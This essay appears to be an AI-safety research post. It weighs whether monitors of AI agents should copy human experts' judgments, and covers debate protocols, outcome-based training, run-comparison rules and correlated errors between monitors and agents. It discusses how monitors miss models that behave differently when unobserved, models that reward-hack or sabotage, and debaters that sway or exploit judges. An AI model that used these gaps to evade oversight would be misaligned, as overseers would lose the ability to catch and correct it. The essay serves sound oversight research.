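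Copying can keep responsibility clear, because a monitor that drafts the usual report leaves a named analyst to sign it. But the signature adds little accountability if the analyst has no time to check the report. Sophos's triage system closed roughly 1.9 million alerts in six months, and spending one minute on each would have taken about 30 people working full time. A company can also make a named person responsible for a monitor of any design, so copying has only a small advantage here.

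The best argument for copying experts is that developers often have no outcomes to train on. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Experts' opinions may then be the only labels available. But without outcomes, the experts can't learn from their mistakes either. The same paper argues that on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct.

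### Familiar errors and strange ones

Defenders of copying can reply that human errors are at least familiar. A supervisor in a fingerprint laboratory knows that examiners wrongly exclude distorted prints, and can ask for a second look at those prints. AI errors may not resemble human ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI researcher that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

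This is a reasonable point, but copying doesn't remove the strange errors. A monitor that copies experts is usually still a language model, which can lose track of a long investigation or invent a reason for its verdict, so it may make the experts' errors as well as its own.

Reviewers also struggle to catch familiar errors that they would make themselves. For example, most examiners who saw the distorted print wrongly excluded it. According to the paper, training on human approval also concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. So the familiarity of human errors helps most in a profession that has measured its errors and knows where they occur. Fingerprint examiners have begun to measure theirs, but there is much less such evidence for security analysts.

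### Removing the steps that cause errors

The alternative closest to copying is to keep the expert's workflow but drop the steps that distort judgment, for example by hiding triage notes from the monitor. This fixes only known problems, because the developer needs evidence about which steps distort judgment.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this approach with a mathematical guarantee about the effect of measured biases on an AI judge's scores. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, so a judge could pass while being consistently wrong. It also acknowledges that the guarantee can mislead if the measurements miss a bias larger than any they include. The measurements can also underestimate a known bias if the sample is small.

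It is safer to test each doubtful step than to remove every untested one, since most of an analyst's manual is untested and some of it is probably useful. Removal can discard relevant information, as happened when researchers in the FBI/Ames study withheld the gun and its history from firearms examiners. To decide whether to keep a step, developers can run the monitor with and without it on cases with known answers and compare the error rates.

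### Training on known outcomes

A monitor trained on what really happened doesn't have to learn experts' mistakes. This approach needs many cases where someone found out the truth, and the cases people investigate are rarely typical.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor screens another model's answers. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random reviews can catch errors even if the auditor never flags anything, but the reviewed answers are still not a representative sample.

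In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and a monitor flags 80 of them along with 198 harmless ones. Investigators look into all 278 flagged sessions and a random 5% of the other 9,722, which is about 486 sessions. On average, this sample will include one of the 20 bad sessions the monitor missed. About 11% of the investigated sessions are then bad, compared with 1% of all sessions, and the monitor appears to have missed 1 of 81 bad sessions when it actually missed 20 of 100.

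The developer can correct the estimate by counting each randomly chosen session 20 times, but the result then depends on whether the investigators happen to find no missed sessions, one, or two. They have a 36% chance of finding none, which would make the monitor look perfect. A new monitor trained on these cases would also learn almost entirely from problems the old one could already catch, so it would in effect copy the old monitor.

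The investigators can also be wrong. The training target in the auditing scheme is the judge's verdict, which the paper distinguishes from true correctness. If the judge is a human expert, training on "outcomes" is still partly training on expert opinion.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by planting the bad cases themselves, or by training on an easier task with checkable answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers a developer who trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design experiments that reveal dishonesty. If those tests don't measure honesty, the model may get very good at predicting the results of tests that don't work. The developer also can't tell whether the training carried over to designing experiments unless they have some way to judge that harder task.

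### Replacing judgment with a measured algorithm

PCAST wanted forensic laboratories to turn subjective comparisons into objective methods wherever possible. The equivalent for a monitor is a rule such as "raise an alarm if the agent opens a password file that the task doesn't require". A developer can specify exactly what triggers the alarm and measure the rule's false positive rate by running it on millions of harmless sessions, but someone has to know in advance what to look for.

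An explicit rule for comparing two runs can help catch some problems that no expert could find by reading a single log. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) discusses problems that consist of a difference between runs, such as a model behaving differently when it believes that someone is watching. When researchers told a monitoring model to imagine the second run, it did no better than chance. It regained its ability to detect the problem only when it had both a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two.

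A monitor that copies an analyst who reads only one log would miss problems that show up only when logs are compared, even if the analyst never made a mistake. Rules that compare logs can catch these problems, but each rule catches only the kind of difference it checks for. A rule that checks whether the model works more slowly when unobserved won't detect that the model also leaks data.

Many of a monitor's decisions don't reduce to a comparison, so a developer might try a trained classifier instead. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models" against three language models on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but they were significantly more accurate than either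 decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

The decision models and the language models made many of the same errors. On the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The correct answers came from human ratings, and Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that noisy labels, or conventions the raters never stated, could explain part of the pattern.

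These classifiers output probabilities, but that doesn't make them the kind of objective method PCAST had in mind. Nobody specified which features they should use, and one of them is itself a retrained language model.

### Debates that survive some human error

Debate breaks a question that people can't judge into smaller ones that they can. The two AI systems attack the weakest parts of each other's cases until they reach a question simple enough for a person. In a simple version, one wrong human answer can decide the whole debate. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a way around this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*:

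1. The designers assume that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, say 1%, without knowing which ones.
2. One AI system, Alice, will argue that a claim is true, and another, Bob, will try to refute it.
3. Before they begin, Bob commits to a rule that marks certain questions as ones people get wrong. The rule may mark at most 1% of questions.
4. The rule would be too long to write out, so the designers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to mark each question. They reset Cliff after every answer so that it can't adapt to the debate.
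5. They ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that it stays within the 1%.
6. Alice and Bob debate. Bob chooses the answer to any question that Cliff marks, and people answer the rest.

If a false claim looks true only because of people's mistakes, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. He can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so Alice needs an argument that still holds after any 1% of the answers are changed. If there are 10,000 possible questions, Bob can mark 100. Alice will lose if her argument rests on one answer, but she will win if it needs the support of most of 301 answers and has the support of all of them, because Bob would have to change 151.

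The post describes two difficulties. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate starts.

A more basic problem is that the 1% error rate could refer either to the questions people normally face or to those that trained debaters lead them to. People might answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly and still get nearly all of a debate's strange questions wrong. A developer can record which questions a debate produces, but this record doesn't show how often people answer them correctly.

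Measuring the share over ordinary questions can also make it too hard to defend a true claim. Wei Dai commented on the post that the facts relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If there were a million questions in the example, Bob could mark 10,000 and overturn all 301 of the answers that Alice needs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) avoids this problem with a related assumption, which requires the result to stay the same if a small share of the answers used in that computation change.

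Wei Dai also asked how anyone could verify the share by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving suggested comparing people's answers with those of more expert teams, or raising the assumed share until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". It measures how much human error the system can allow for and still do useful work, which may be less than people actually make. A debate designed for a 1% error rate has the same weakness as a copied workflow if nobody has measured how often the people in the debate make mistakes.

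Debaters may also be able to raise people's error rate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or faulty logic, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Judgments moved towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points on average (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

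The study was too small to show that any single style worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average overstates the effect of a randomly chosen style. But a debater trained to win would select for effective styles too.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that deals with fragile arguments more directly. Alice breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob either disputes one of them or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a misdescribed paper by picking one at random. If Alice says only 50 do, a single mistake could reverse the result,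 and Bob can win by pointing this out.

The debate continues in the same way on whichever paper Bob picks. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking correctly at each of three levels, a debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Checking every claim could mean reading nearly a million.

This stops a few wrong answers from deciding the result, but it doesn't help if people misjudge most of the papers for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* objects to existing debate protocols for this reason. For example, ten papers may all rely on one mistaken theory of how models behave, and a person who accepts that theory will approve all ten.

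### Debate with human and AI judges

People are too slow to judge every debate used in training, so developers would like to use AI judges instead. This is a useful test of copying in general, because a procedure that makes people more accurate might not make a model more accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people divided among five versions. In the main version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the people began with a false belief about the topic. The researchers gave the same task to AI judges.

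| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2, and the loss for Gemma, were statistically significant. People who heard from a single AI system arguing for one answer didn't improve (51% before and 49% after), so the opposing argument seems to have mattered.

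Most of the models were still more accurate than people at the end. They probably knew many of the facts from training, which left them little room to improve. To give them more room, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false in half the cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%, while the other three large models hardly changed. A model may keep to a belief because it was instructed to, so this isn't quite the same as correcting a person's mistake.

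The paper's title overstates its results, since debate helped some models. But the results do show that a developer can't assume a procedure will help a model as much as it helps people. Weighting votes by confidence, for example, raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65% but produced no significant gain in groups of models.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what the judge already knows. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure tested, though those AI models are now old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helps an AI judge only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

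Debate with a weaker AI judge can also be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this kind of debate made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored. However, the researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them, for example with word limits.

### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

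A monitor that doesn't copy experts can still make the same errors as the agent it watches. The monitor is usually a language model, and developers may have trained both on much of the same data.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

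Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, so judges overrated models less accurate than themselves.

A monitor from another company may not provide an independent check. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07 on average) than with those of leading models from other companies (0.42). But the small models were much less accurate, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get an independent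 check.

These studies used question-answering tasks, where a wrong answer is normally an honest mistake. They suggest that if an agent wrongly believes a command is safe, a similar monitor may believe it too. They are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage, because the agent knows it isn't doing good work.

One reason to consider copying experts is that models can share errors, and a monitor trained on experts' verdicts might notice what the agent overlooks. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels when the two made different mistakes. But that supervisor was another model, so the result doesn't show that training on human verdicts would make a monitor's errors less like the agent's. A developer could test this by taking errors that the agent fails to recognise in its own work and counting how many the monitor also misses.

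### When copying is better

Copying experts makes sense when the question is how people would interpret a policy, since their judgment is then the standard. It also makes sense when tests have shown that the experts are accurate on similar cases and nobody can turn their skill into a rule. It is a poor choice when the answer depends on a comparison the experts never make, or when they share a known error that the developer can't remove.

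The choice also depends on how many cases have known answers. A developer with only 300 confirmed bad cases should probably keep them all for testing, because even catching all 300 would only show that the miss rate is probably below about 1%. It can train on expert verdicts instead, which are usually much easier to collect. A developer with many thousands of varied confirmed cases can train on some of them, so it has much less reason to copy the experts' verdicts on matters of fact.
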